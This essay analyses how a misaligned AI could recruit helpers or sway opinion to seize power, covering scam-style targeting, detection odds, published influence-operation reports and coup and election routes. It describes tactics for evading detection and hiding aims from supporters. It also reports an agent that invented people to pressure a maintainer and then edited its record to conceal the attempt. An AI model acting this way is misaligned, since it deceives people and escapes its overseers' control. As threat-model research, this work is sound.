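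For competition to limit influence, rivals also have to notice the influence and reach the same people. In an election, each side expects the other to campaign and prepares a reply. But nobody prepares a reply to a slightly slanted summary of a historical strike, because nobody knows it needs one. And someone who uses only one chatbot won't see its competitors' answers. Competition is therefore likely to be a much better defence against an open campaign than against a quiet bias in a product that everybody uses.

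### What repeated conversations might change

All of these estimates are for a single conversation. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust and form relationships with them, but they add that sustaining this would be expensive. That is true for a campaign that has to buy each conversation, since a weekly chat at $3.68 would cost about $190 per person per year. A popular chatbot wouldn't have this problem, because its users come back on their own and some of them pay.

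More conversations might not mean more influence. Baum and colleagues note that academics and political commentators have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media build up with repeated exposure, although this is very hard to measure. Repetition can also backfire. A study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to understand over time and became more supportive of action. Those biased against it found the messages exhausting and became less supportive.

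If repeated conversations with an AI worked the same way, they would persuade people who already liked the AI and annoy its critics, and average opinion might hardly change. But an AI could detect that someone was tired of a subject, drop it for a month, and then try a different argument.

A direct test of this view would require giving randomly chosen users a slanted version of an ordinary chatbot for several months, then comparing their opinions with those of other users. A chatbot company could do this more easily than a university because it already has the users. But it would be running an influence operation on its own customers unless it told them about the experiment, and telling them might change how they behave.

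## Whether numbers can substitute for skill by finding the most persuadable

An AI trying to change public opinion needs a decent average effect across everyone it reaches, but one looking for helpers could talk to a hundred million people, fail with almost all of them, and keep talking to the few who responded strongly.

The effect on these few people can be undetectable in an average. Suppose a conversation moves one person in 100,000 from 0 to 100 on a scale of devotion to the AI and has no effect on anybody else. The average effect is 0.001 points, too small for any experiment to distinguish from zero. At that rate, we would expect the experiments on AI persuasion to have included only about one such person in total, and the researchers would have had no reason to notice. The experiments are good evidence about opinions, but they can't rule out rare and extreme effects.

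### Why scammers mention Nigeria

Email scammers also look for a few unusual people in a huge population. Their best-known email offers the reader a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa, and most readers find it ridiculous. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) reports that 51% of the emails on one website that collects scam emails mention Nigeria, and another 34% mention a different West African country. The scammers are lying anyway, so they could easily name a country that readers associate less with scams, such as Switzerland.

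Herley's explanation is that the email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up somebody's time. If the person who replied later gets suspicious, that time is wasted. A more believable email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but also many more who would back out. The absurd story puts off the people who would back out, so those who reply tend to be the most gullible.

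Let G be the net gain from a target who pays, and C the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. Pursuing everybody makes money only if:

share of people who would pay > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everybody profits only if the gain is more than 99 times the cost. If one in 100,000 would pay, the gain has to be about 100,000 times the cost. If the cost is zero, as it nearly is for ordinary spam, pursuing everybody is profitable as long as anyone would pay.

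An AI could make the correspondence almost as cheap as the first email. Suppose an AI inside a popular chatbot talks to 100,000 people once, picks the 100 most promising, and has another 100 conversations with each of them. At the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid to run their chatbot, the first conversations would cost $5,000 and the follow-up $500. Human persuaders cost over $3 a conversation, so the follow-up alone would cost more than $30,000. If the AI had to recruit people through Meta adverts at $3.68 a conversation, the first conversations would cost $368,000.

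An AI that approaches the wrong person wastes money and may also be reported. To limit that risk, it has to approach only the people who seem most likely to agree, and so it misses most of those who would have said yes. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is a viable target for a scammer, who earns 100 times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. A population of 200 million then contains 2,000 viable targets, but the scammer has to guess who they are. Herley measures the scammer's accuracy by how often he would rank a viable person above a non-viable one when shown one of each. The table uses Herley's figures to show how many viable targets the scammer would pursue to maximize his profit.

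| Pairs ranked correctly | Share of viable targets pursued | Number out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19% | 4 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 70 |
| 99% | 32% | 642 |

Herley's text gives 80 targets for the 90% case, but this seems to be a slip, because his curves give about 80 for 95%. Either way, the scammer leaves nearly all of the 2,000 alone, because he can't pursue them without also pursuing too many people who would never pay.

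A scammer needs examples of past victims to get better at guessing who will fall for the scam. Herley thinks it might take hundreds of them to reach 99% accuracy, and a scammer can't find that many until he is already good at guessing. An AI inside a chatbot would know far more about each person than a scammer does, but it would have no examples of people who had helped an AI take power. It would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how attached a user seemed to the chatbot.

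Defenders can also make the guessing harder. Some people pretend to fall for scams to waste scammers' time, and Herley calculates that this hurts scammers most when real victims are rare. For one kind of scammer, a tenfold cut in the share of viable targets reduces the number of victims 45-fold if the share starts at one in 100, but 3,500-fold if it starts at one in 100,000. AI companies or the police could similarly pose as willing helpers.

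### How many helpers a pool contains

The number of helpers an AI could find depends on how many people it can choose from:

expected helpers = size of the pool × share who would become committed helpers

Nobody knows this share. The table assumes that it is one in 100,000 in every pool.

| Pool | Expected helpers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion chatbot users | 10,000 | practically 100% |
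| 1 million people | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 people | 1 | 63% |
| 2,000 employees with the needed access | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 named people | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

Running more instances would not help with the last two pools, because a few dozen instances could already talk to all 2,000 employees in a day. The AI would need a larger pool or a higher rate. For a 50% chance of finding one helper among the employees, the rate would have to be about one in 2,900, or 35 times higher.

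Greater skill might raise the rate that much. Suppose people's willingness to help after talking to the AI follows a bell curve, and only the one person in 100,000 who is at least 4.3 standard deviations above average becomes a committed helper. If a better persuader raised everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, about eight times as many people would reach that level. With an increase of a full standard deviation, 55 times as many would, and we would expect about one among the 2,000 employees. So skill could matter much more for recruitment than for average opinion, where doubling the effect only doubles the total. But this depends on the shape of the far end of the curve, which nobody has measured.

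The employees may also differ from the general public. They might be fonder of their company's models than most people are, or warier because they know how the models can go wrong. A rate estimated from a billion chatbot users is weak evidence about either possibility.

Numbers can therefore replace skill only where recruits are interchangeable and the pool is large. An AI with a popular chatbot could fail 99,999 times out of 100,000 and still find enough people to receive parcels, but that success rate would be too low if it needed one of those 2,000 employees.

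### People whom chatbots may have affected strongly

The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, but there is some evidence about how many people already have an unusually intense relationship with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to it emotionally. OpenAI doesn't give numbers of people, but with about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, these percentages would come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million, with some people in both groups.

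OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose only 0.05% of users were really that attached, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, and about two-thirds of those flags would be mistakes. The estimate for psychosis or mania also doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since some people in every society have these symptoms and many of them now use chatbots.

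Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that a chatbot had distorted what people believed or did. They used Claude to rate about 1.5 million of the public's conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In about 720 of them (0.048%), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of these people had filed documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. In about another 270 (0.018%), users seemed to have acted against their own values. They had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it.

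Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports how often users showed severe attachment to Claude or treated it as an authority whose judgement they should submit to. The table includes these figures.

| Sign | Source | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 70 weekly users |
| Heightened emotional attachment | OpenAI | 150 weekly users |
| Severe attachment | Anthropic | 83 conversations |
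| Severe deference to the AI | Anthropic | 26 conversations |
| User adopted a false belief | Sharma and colleagues | 48 conversations |
| User acted against their own values | Sharma and colleagues | 18 conversations |

The Claude figures count conversations, so multiplying them by the number of users wouldn't tell us how many people are affected. One very dependent person might account for dozens of conversations in a week. The ratings also contain errors. Some conversations were flagged for deference to Claude when the user had actually made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues probably also missed many cases, because they saw each conversation on its own, and someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot.

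Other evidence concerns people who acted on behalf of an AI, such as the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, which critics accused of flattering people. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, mentions this "Keep4o movement". It also claims that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words, but that claim would need much better evidence. A campaign like this would help an AI that was trying to avoid being switched off, and Barnes imagined companion bots provoking something similar. But people also campaign to save television programmes, and wanting to keep a product you enjoy is very different from working for it. The campaign also doesn't show what share of users felt the same, because we see only the people who joined.

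*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who went further. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible cases, mostly Reddit accounts. Many belonged to people who said in spring 2025 that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a conscious being with a name and a personality. They posted its manifestos, argued for AI rights, and spread prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved descriptions of a persona so it could continue on another company's model. In many accounts, posts about the AI replaced the person's earlier topics.

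Lopez's observations are informal. She looked for strange accounts, had no comparison group, and didn't estimate how many users had tried the same prompts and got bored. She reports that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. Some of these people might have devoted themselves to another unusual cause if chatbots hadn't existed. Still, her examples are closer to recruitment than anything in the two companies' statistics, because these people spent months working toward what appeared to be their chatbot's goals.

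### Would these people help an AI take over?

If 150 in every 100,000 users are strongly attached to a chatbot, getting one committed helper per 100,000 would require one in 150 of them to go much further, which doesn't seem absurd. But neither this evidence nor the petition experiments show how many people would make real sacrifices for an AI, such as risking their job or breaking the law.

Being distressed or attached to a chatbot is also different from being willing to obey it. Most of the people in the Claude conversations wanted help with their own lives. They asked what to say to an ex-partner and sent the answer, but a request from Claude to rent it a server would probably have confused them. Anthropic emphasises that these users were not passively manipulated, because they sought out the answers and usually accepted them with little resistance. A user who wants the chatbot to confirm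 that his neighbours are spying on him may stop using it as soon as it disagrees.

On the other hand, people who submit to an AI's judgement may follow its suggestions on other matters too. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations rated as having at least a moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Signs that this had happened were more common when the user was attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. The correlation doesn't show that attachment caused anyone to act, but a recruiting AI could still use both traits to decide whom to spend more time on.

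People who seem to be obeying an AI may also be acting out of kindness. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that the users who post manifestos may think they are giving humanitarian aid to conscious beings in danger. If so, the AI wouldn't need to break down anyone's judgement, and its potential helpers would include thoughtful people who worry about how companies treat AI systems. But someone who would sign a petition for an AI's rights out of compassion, or even hide a copy of it, might be horrified by a plan to take control from humans, so the AI would have to keep its real aim secret from these supporters.

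Even a devoted helper may have no useful access. Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to raise concern, with about 8% having at least a moderate potential for distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. This doesn't prove that programmers are resistant, since the same person can ask about both code and a divorce. But some people who follow these cases online have the impression that engineers and security experts rarely become attached to chatbots. Lopez did find successful software developers among the people affected, so the pool of persuadable people probably includes a few with technical skills.

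The most strongly affected people may also make poor conspirators. Someone in a manic episode is unlikely to follow a plan for six months or keep it secret. Many of the users Lopez describes posted the same messages across so many forums that moderators shut them down. Posting that widely can help spread an idea, but it would endanger a covert operation.

Loyalty to one AI might not transfer to another, either. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted that particular model, and they might resent an AI that replaced it instead of supporting it. Some users have moved a favourite persona from one company's model to another's, so an AI might win them over by pretending to be that persona, but they would be unusually likely to notice a poor imitation.

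### A small group with a shared AI

An AI could make a few thousand scattered helpers more dangerous by introducing them to each other, even if each has only a laptop and some free time. Some people who worry about this imagine a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, with several talented people attached to it. It encourages them to work together, perhaps to win over a politician who normally avoids computers, improve the AI's abilities or discredit its critics. They all trust the AI, much as members of a group often trust a human leader.

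Matching people in this way can make a large pool far more useful. Suppose a job needs five skills, and one person in 100 has each skill, independently of the others. Only one person in ten billion would have all five. But 10,000 helpers would include about 100 people with each skill, enough for about 100 teams of five. The AI could choose members who got on well, divide the work among them, and help people with different expertise, such as an engineer and a fundraiser, understand each other.

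A team could also obtain access that none of its members has. The expected number of helpers among the 2,000 employees in the table is 0.02. But if 100 of the 10,000 outside helpers applied to work there, each with an independent 1% chance of being hired, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got a job. This would take months, and the new employee might not get near the right system. Still, a large pool can sometimes make up for a lack of insiders if the plan can wait and the employer doesn't screen out such applicants.

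The groups Lopez found were much less impressive. Users had set up forums and Discord servers for their AI personas, and some let the personas hold long conversations with each other. A few users and their AIs had written plans for replacing human civilisation, which she calls "very silly". So chatbots can already bring strangers together around a shared interest in AI, but she describes no group completing a difficult job that required five people with different skills.

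A shared AI would also have to connect its conversations with all five people and keep track of what each had told it. Ordinary chatbots usually can't do this, so the group would need an agent with its own memory, or members willing to pass messages between their chats. Each new member makes a leak more likely. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of telling an outsider about the plan, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

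## Whether millions of conversations would be noticed

The main drawback of relying on a large number of conversations is that anyone the AI talks to could notice the attempt and tell somebody. An AI that tries to influence ten million people takes that risk with each of them, while one that relies on a group of five helpers takes it with only five.

Let q be the chance that one conversation leads to a credible report, meaning one that somebody with the power to act would take seriously. If the conversations are independent and the AI holds n of them, then:

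chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that q is one in a million.

| Conversations | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

On these numbers, an AI that needs only ten conversations will almost certainly go unreported, while one that needs ten million will almost certainly be reported at least once. But q is unlikely to be the same for both. Someone whom an AI asks for a password has much more to report than someone who gets a slightly one-sided explanation of a tax. If one in ten people would report a request for a password, ten such conversations have a 65% chance of leading to at least one report, about the same as a million conversations in which one person in a million would report. So a plan that involves fewer people isn't necessarily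 less likely to be reported.

It is also doubtful that reports from different conversations are independent, because users may be unable to recognise some kinds of influence at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can recognise what the AI is doing, and a 50% chance that two conversations in a million lead to a report. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that ten million conversations produce a report is about 50%, compared with over 99.99% if reports were independent, and another ten million conversations would hardly raise it.

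### When discovery would not matter

Influence that looks like normal advice gives people nothing to report. A user who asks about a tax three times can't tell whether the answers lean one way by design or by chance. An auditor who collects many answers is more likely to detect a bias. If a chatbot should favour each side half the time but favours one side 55% of the time, about 800 answers would usually reveal it. However, the auditor has to pick the right subject and know what a balanced set of answers would look like, and people disagree about that on most political questions.

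In other cases, each exchange is harmless alone and only the whole pattern is deceptive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and nothing in a single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

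The studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so suspicion was evidently common enough to plan for. But a suspicious user saw only one odd match, while Anthropic could see thousands of personas. If the companies that run the models look for mass influence, they are therefore much more likely than their users to discover it.

A report also has no effect if nobody acts on it. Suppose a chatbot service holds a billion conversations, the AI's campaign accounts for ten million of them, and one conversation in 100,000 leads to a mistaken complaint. The company would receive about 10,000 mistaken complaints and ten correct ones. It couldn't trust them all, because people abuse complaint systems. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) mentions an operation that used thousands of fake social media accounts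 to report dissidents' accounts.

Action may also come too late. If one conversation in a million led to a credible report, an AI that held a million conversations a day would first be reported after about a day, on average. Real investigations can take far longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) covers an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so the earliest had been public for over a year before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts.

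Discovery would usually be a bigger setback for an AI than for a human propagandist, though. A propagandist who loses an account can open another. Anthropic banned the operator of an AI platform for virologists, who was back within days. But if a developer finds that its model has been manipulating users, it can retrain the model or withdraw it everywhere at once. The developer can also search whatever conversations it has kept, so one credible report could expose millions of earlier attempts.

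### What recorded operations look like

The best public records of AI-assisted influence operations are the threat reports that AI companies publish about people they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, a count that includes networks engaged in scams and hacking as well as influence operations. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

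Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Operation | Claude accounts | What it produced or ran | Category | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | 1 | Daily content for a radio station | Four | Outside tip |
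| French advertising agency | 1 | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Two | Own investigation |
| Malaysian election platform | 1 | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two | Own detection systems |
| Workers for Russian state media | 4 | Articles and broadcast scripts | Not rated | Own detection systems |
| Iranian state institutions | 3 | Campaign plans and posts in six languages | Three | Own investigation |
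| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | At least 300 false stories | Three | Own investigation |
| Iranian opposition group | Not given | Impersonation, fake spokespeople, Instagram accounts | Two | Own investigation |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Batches of 50 tweets | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 1 | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three | Own investigation |

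Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic saw hardly any reaction to most of them. Some of the higher ratings may overstate an operation's reach. The Bangladeshi operation got a Category Three rating because its videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

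OpenAI's cases look similar. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China, one blaming data centres for high electricity prices and the other attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate effort to promote a supposed institute of experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical social media posts had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three.

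The main exception came in October 2026. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI had found its first Category Five operation, a Russian-run research centre aimed at Latin America. The operation had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. But its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they worked for. According to NDTV, they seem to have produced most of the original content. The operators' account of their success is unreliable, because they asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could take credit for.

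The operations that reached real audiences mostly reached them through institutions that already had an audience. The one in the Central African Republic used a radio station, and the Iranian one used genuine news outlets. Adding fake accounts achieved much less. This fits the sceptics' view that attention is scarcer than content, and the observation in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

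The reports can't establish that AI influence operations usually fail or that companies usually catch them, because they include only detected operations, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Suppose there are 10 noisy operations and 90 quiet ones, and companies detect 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They would find nine of each, so quiet operations would seem to make up half of the total instead of 90%. Early detection also partly explains the low engagement, since Anthropic often sees operations while people are still building them and stopped several before they could find an audience.

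The recorded cases also differ from an AI acting on its own in how investigators identified the culprits. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their roles were, whereas a misaligned AI has no employer to mention. However, its developer may be able to read its reasoning, which investigators can't do with a human propagandist.

One of the nine operations came close to the personal influence that worries people who write about AI companions. Members of the Iranian opposition network had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that an AI was involved. The agent was impersonating someone they already trusted, so it didn't have to earn their trust.

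### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an AI agent try to persuade a particular person without any human telling it to. AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

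In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. When someone challenged the proposed change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

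This was a small version of the fake crowds that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about, and it failed against one person doing an ordinary code review. The maintainer didn't have to out-argue anyone because they could inspect the code, but a politician judging an aide's loyalty has no such test.

The case also shows that a discovery rate of one in a million would be misleading for a plan like this. The agent approached very few people, and AISI still discovered it within about three days. Unusual data leaving a test system raised the alarm, though, not a complaint from anyone the agent had tried to deceive. After the alert, staff could read the agent's full record and shut down all the runs within an hour. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to an AI's activity.

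AISI is cautious about how much to infer. Some tasks were set up wrongly, so the agent believed it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. It is also unclear when the agent understood that the people were real. But AISI had not told it to deceive anyone, and says that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant. One maintainer's refusal is little evidence of how the next would respond, particularly if the next is tired or reviewing code alone.

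### What official thresholds measure

AI companies and regulators also try to identify dangerous persuasive ability before anyone can use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks the company tests its models for, originally included persuasion. Under the first version, from December 2023, a model reached "High" if its content was nearly as persuasive as that of a country's most effective campaigners, and "Critical" if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Both levels were defined by skill rather than total influence, and "Critical" came close to describing the ability an AI would need to win over any key person it chose.

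OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. That version of the framework therefore set no threshold for skill per conversation or for total influence. OpenAI does look at reach in its investigations, but they are designed to catch people who misuse ChatGPT, not a bias in ChatGPT itself.

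The criteria suit sudden disasters better than gradual ones. A drift in opinion like the one Altman described might never look severe in any one month, even if it eventually became impossible to remedy.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, as a "critical capability level" at which a model may need stronger safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition covers both skill and total influence, since it includes both the model's effect on people over the course of their interactions with it and the amount of harm that would result. However, it covers people misusing a model, not a model that manipulates people for its own ends.

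The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect it. The code too covers both kinds of influence, because it addresses persuasive ability and damage to democratic processes, and treats the number of users as a factor that can increase risk. But developers set their own levels of unacceptable risk, so there is no common threshold, in percentage points or number of people, at which a model fails.

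Persuasive skill is much easier to test before release than total influence. A developer can measure skill with an experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but it can't know in advance how many people will use the model, how often they will return, or whether they will start asking it whom to vote for. A threshold for total influence would only work if the developer kept checking the model against it as the audience grew, because a model that was harmless with 10,000 users might not be with 800 million.

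## How many people each route to takeover needs

An AI takeover might need the cooperation of millions of people, a handful, or nobody, depending on how the AI went about it. Political scientists have studied how many people human rulers need to gain power and how many they need to keep it, and the two numbers can be very different.

### The supporters a ruler can't lose

In their study of how rulers keep power, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues call the people who have a say in choosing the ruler the selectorate, and the part of it that keeps the ruler in office the winning coalition. Louis XIV's winning coalition was a handful of courtiers, officers and officials, while an American president's is the smallest number of voters who could have elected her. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that governments differ only in how many essential supporters they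 have. According to FEE's 2012 review of the book, the theory also applies to businesses, and its terms for the members of the winning coalition and the wider pool are "essentials" and "interchangeables".

These terms roughly match key people and interchangeable recruits, but the theory adds that the size of the pool affects how much power each supporter has. If a ruler needs ten generals and only twelve people could do the job, each general can demand a lot, but if 10,000 could do it, the ruler can replace anyone who complains. An AI that wanted to stay in power would therefore want a small coalition drawn from a large pool. It could also keep its supporters loyal with rewards, which takes resources but no exceptional persuasive skill.

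### One gatekeeper or one company

To be released by a gatekeeper, an AI has to persuade one key person to take an action with serious downsides, so its persuasive skill decides the outcome. But many agents already have internet access, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that they can hack. If an AI can break out, it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

An AI company has more key people, and some are easy to overlook. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's six-person board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The four directors could take control of the company but couldn't keep it without the staff.

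Even if an AI won over a chief executive and he gave it authority over the company's computers, engineers could object, resign or talk to journalists. But they have this power only while the company needs them. If AI systems did most of the research, a walkout would do much less damage, and the AI might need the support of only the chief executive and a majority of the board. Persuasive skill would still matter with those few people, though less if they already trusted the AI.

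### Coups

A coup usually involves many more people than a boardroom fight, but most of them only have to do nothing. For *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects comparisons to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

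A simple model shows what this means for one officer. Suppose she thinks the coup will succeed with probability s. If she joins and it fails, she loses a, which may be her freedom or her life. If she stays loyal and the government falls, she loses b, which may be only her job. She does better by joining if:

s > a ÷ (a + b)

If a is four times as large as b, she should join only if she thinks the coup has more than an 80% chance of succeeding. Her opinion of the government doesn't appear in the formula. The plotters therefore have to persuade her that the other officers are already on their side. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of the book, *Seizing Power*. This is why plotters so often try to capture the main radio station.

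A minority can win a coup if officers believe that the rest of the military has already joined it. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, gives the example of plotters who control a tenth of the military. The other nine-tenths may prefer the old government, but if each officer thinks the rest have switched sides, nobody wants to be the first to resist. Davidson describes a common tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects.

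Senior officers can make such an announcement more believable. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021). Attempts led by officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for those led by outsiders.

We can't conclude that an AI with one general on its side would have a three-in-four chance. The data include only open attempts, and a general who expects to fail will probably never make one. Davidson says coups are very rare in robust democracies, so the countries in the data are unusually easy places to stage one. Sutton points out that high rank may help simply because it comes with more troops. Albrecht and his co-authors count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days, but a takeover requires control that lasts far longer.

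Singh may also underestimate how much beliefs and civilians matter. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) gives three examples. The German officers who plotted against Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this stopped being credible once people knew Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, rebels seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were leaning their way until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a major television station, but President Erdogan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In each case, one person the plotters hadn't killed, captured or won over did much to stop them. So a coup can depend on key people who might block it as well as on those who lead it.

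To stage a coup, an AI would first need to persuade a few commanders to risk their lives, which takes skill. It would then need to convince thousands of officers that the coup had already won. Many fake voices could help, and in a country full of phones they might work better than a single television broadcast. But officers who knew that an AI could fake a colleague's voice would have good reason to wait for proof, and waiting usually favours the government. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them. The attempt still collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

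### Elections and mass movements

In a close election, modest persuasion of many people could change the result. Donald Trump won the US presidency in 2016 by a combined 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If about 39,000 of his voters there had switched sides, Hillary Clinton would have won. If an AI had talked to a tenth of the 14 million people who voted in those states, and half of that tenth already supported Clinton, it would have needed to switch about one in 18 of the rest. The pro-Harris chatbot in the experiment by Lin and colleagues fell slightly short of that rate, with one in 21 people saying they had changed their minds in Harris's favour.

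The people in that experiment answered straight after the conversation. Nobody knew in advance which three states would decide the 2016 election, and an opposing campaign would have tried to win those voters back. Still, voters are interchangeable and voting takes little effort, so this route depends mostly on how many people the AI reaches. In a landslide, even a very persuasive AI might not reach enough people to change the result. The route also depends on one particular person, the candidate, whose goals have to match the AI's.

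A mass movement requires much more of each person. The best-known estimate of how many people it needs comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that no government in a historical sample had withstood a movement in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the US, this would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that 2 million to 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the US population, joined the "No Kings" protests on 14 June 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025).

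Chenoweth has since warned, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), that the figure is a descriptive statistic rather than a law, and that organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as size. A movement in Bahrain failed even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak, so reaching 3.5% doesn't guarantee success. Nor is it necessary, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it.

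Huge protests may be more a sign that a government is weak than a cause of its fall. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks when so many people would be able to protest peacefully in the first place. If people turn out in huge numbers mostly when a government is already weak, bringing the same number onto the streets against a strong one might achieve much less. Protesters also usually have far more supporters at home, and Chenoweth calls them "the tip of the iceberg" in a passage quoted by the Commons Library. An AI that paid 12 million people to march, or tricked them into it, would not have those other supporters.

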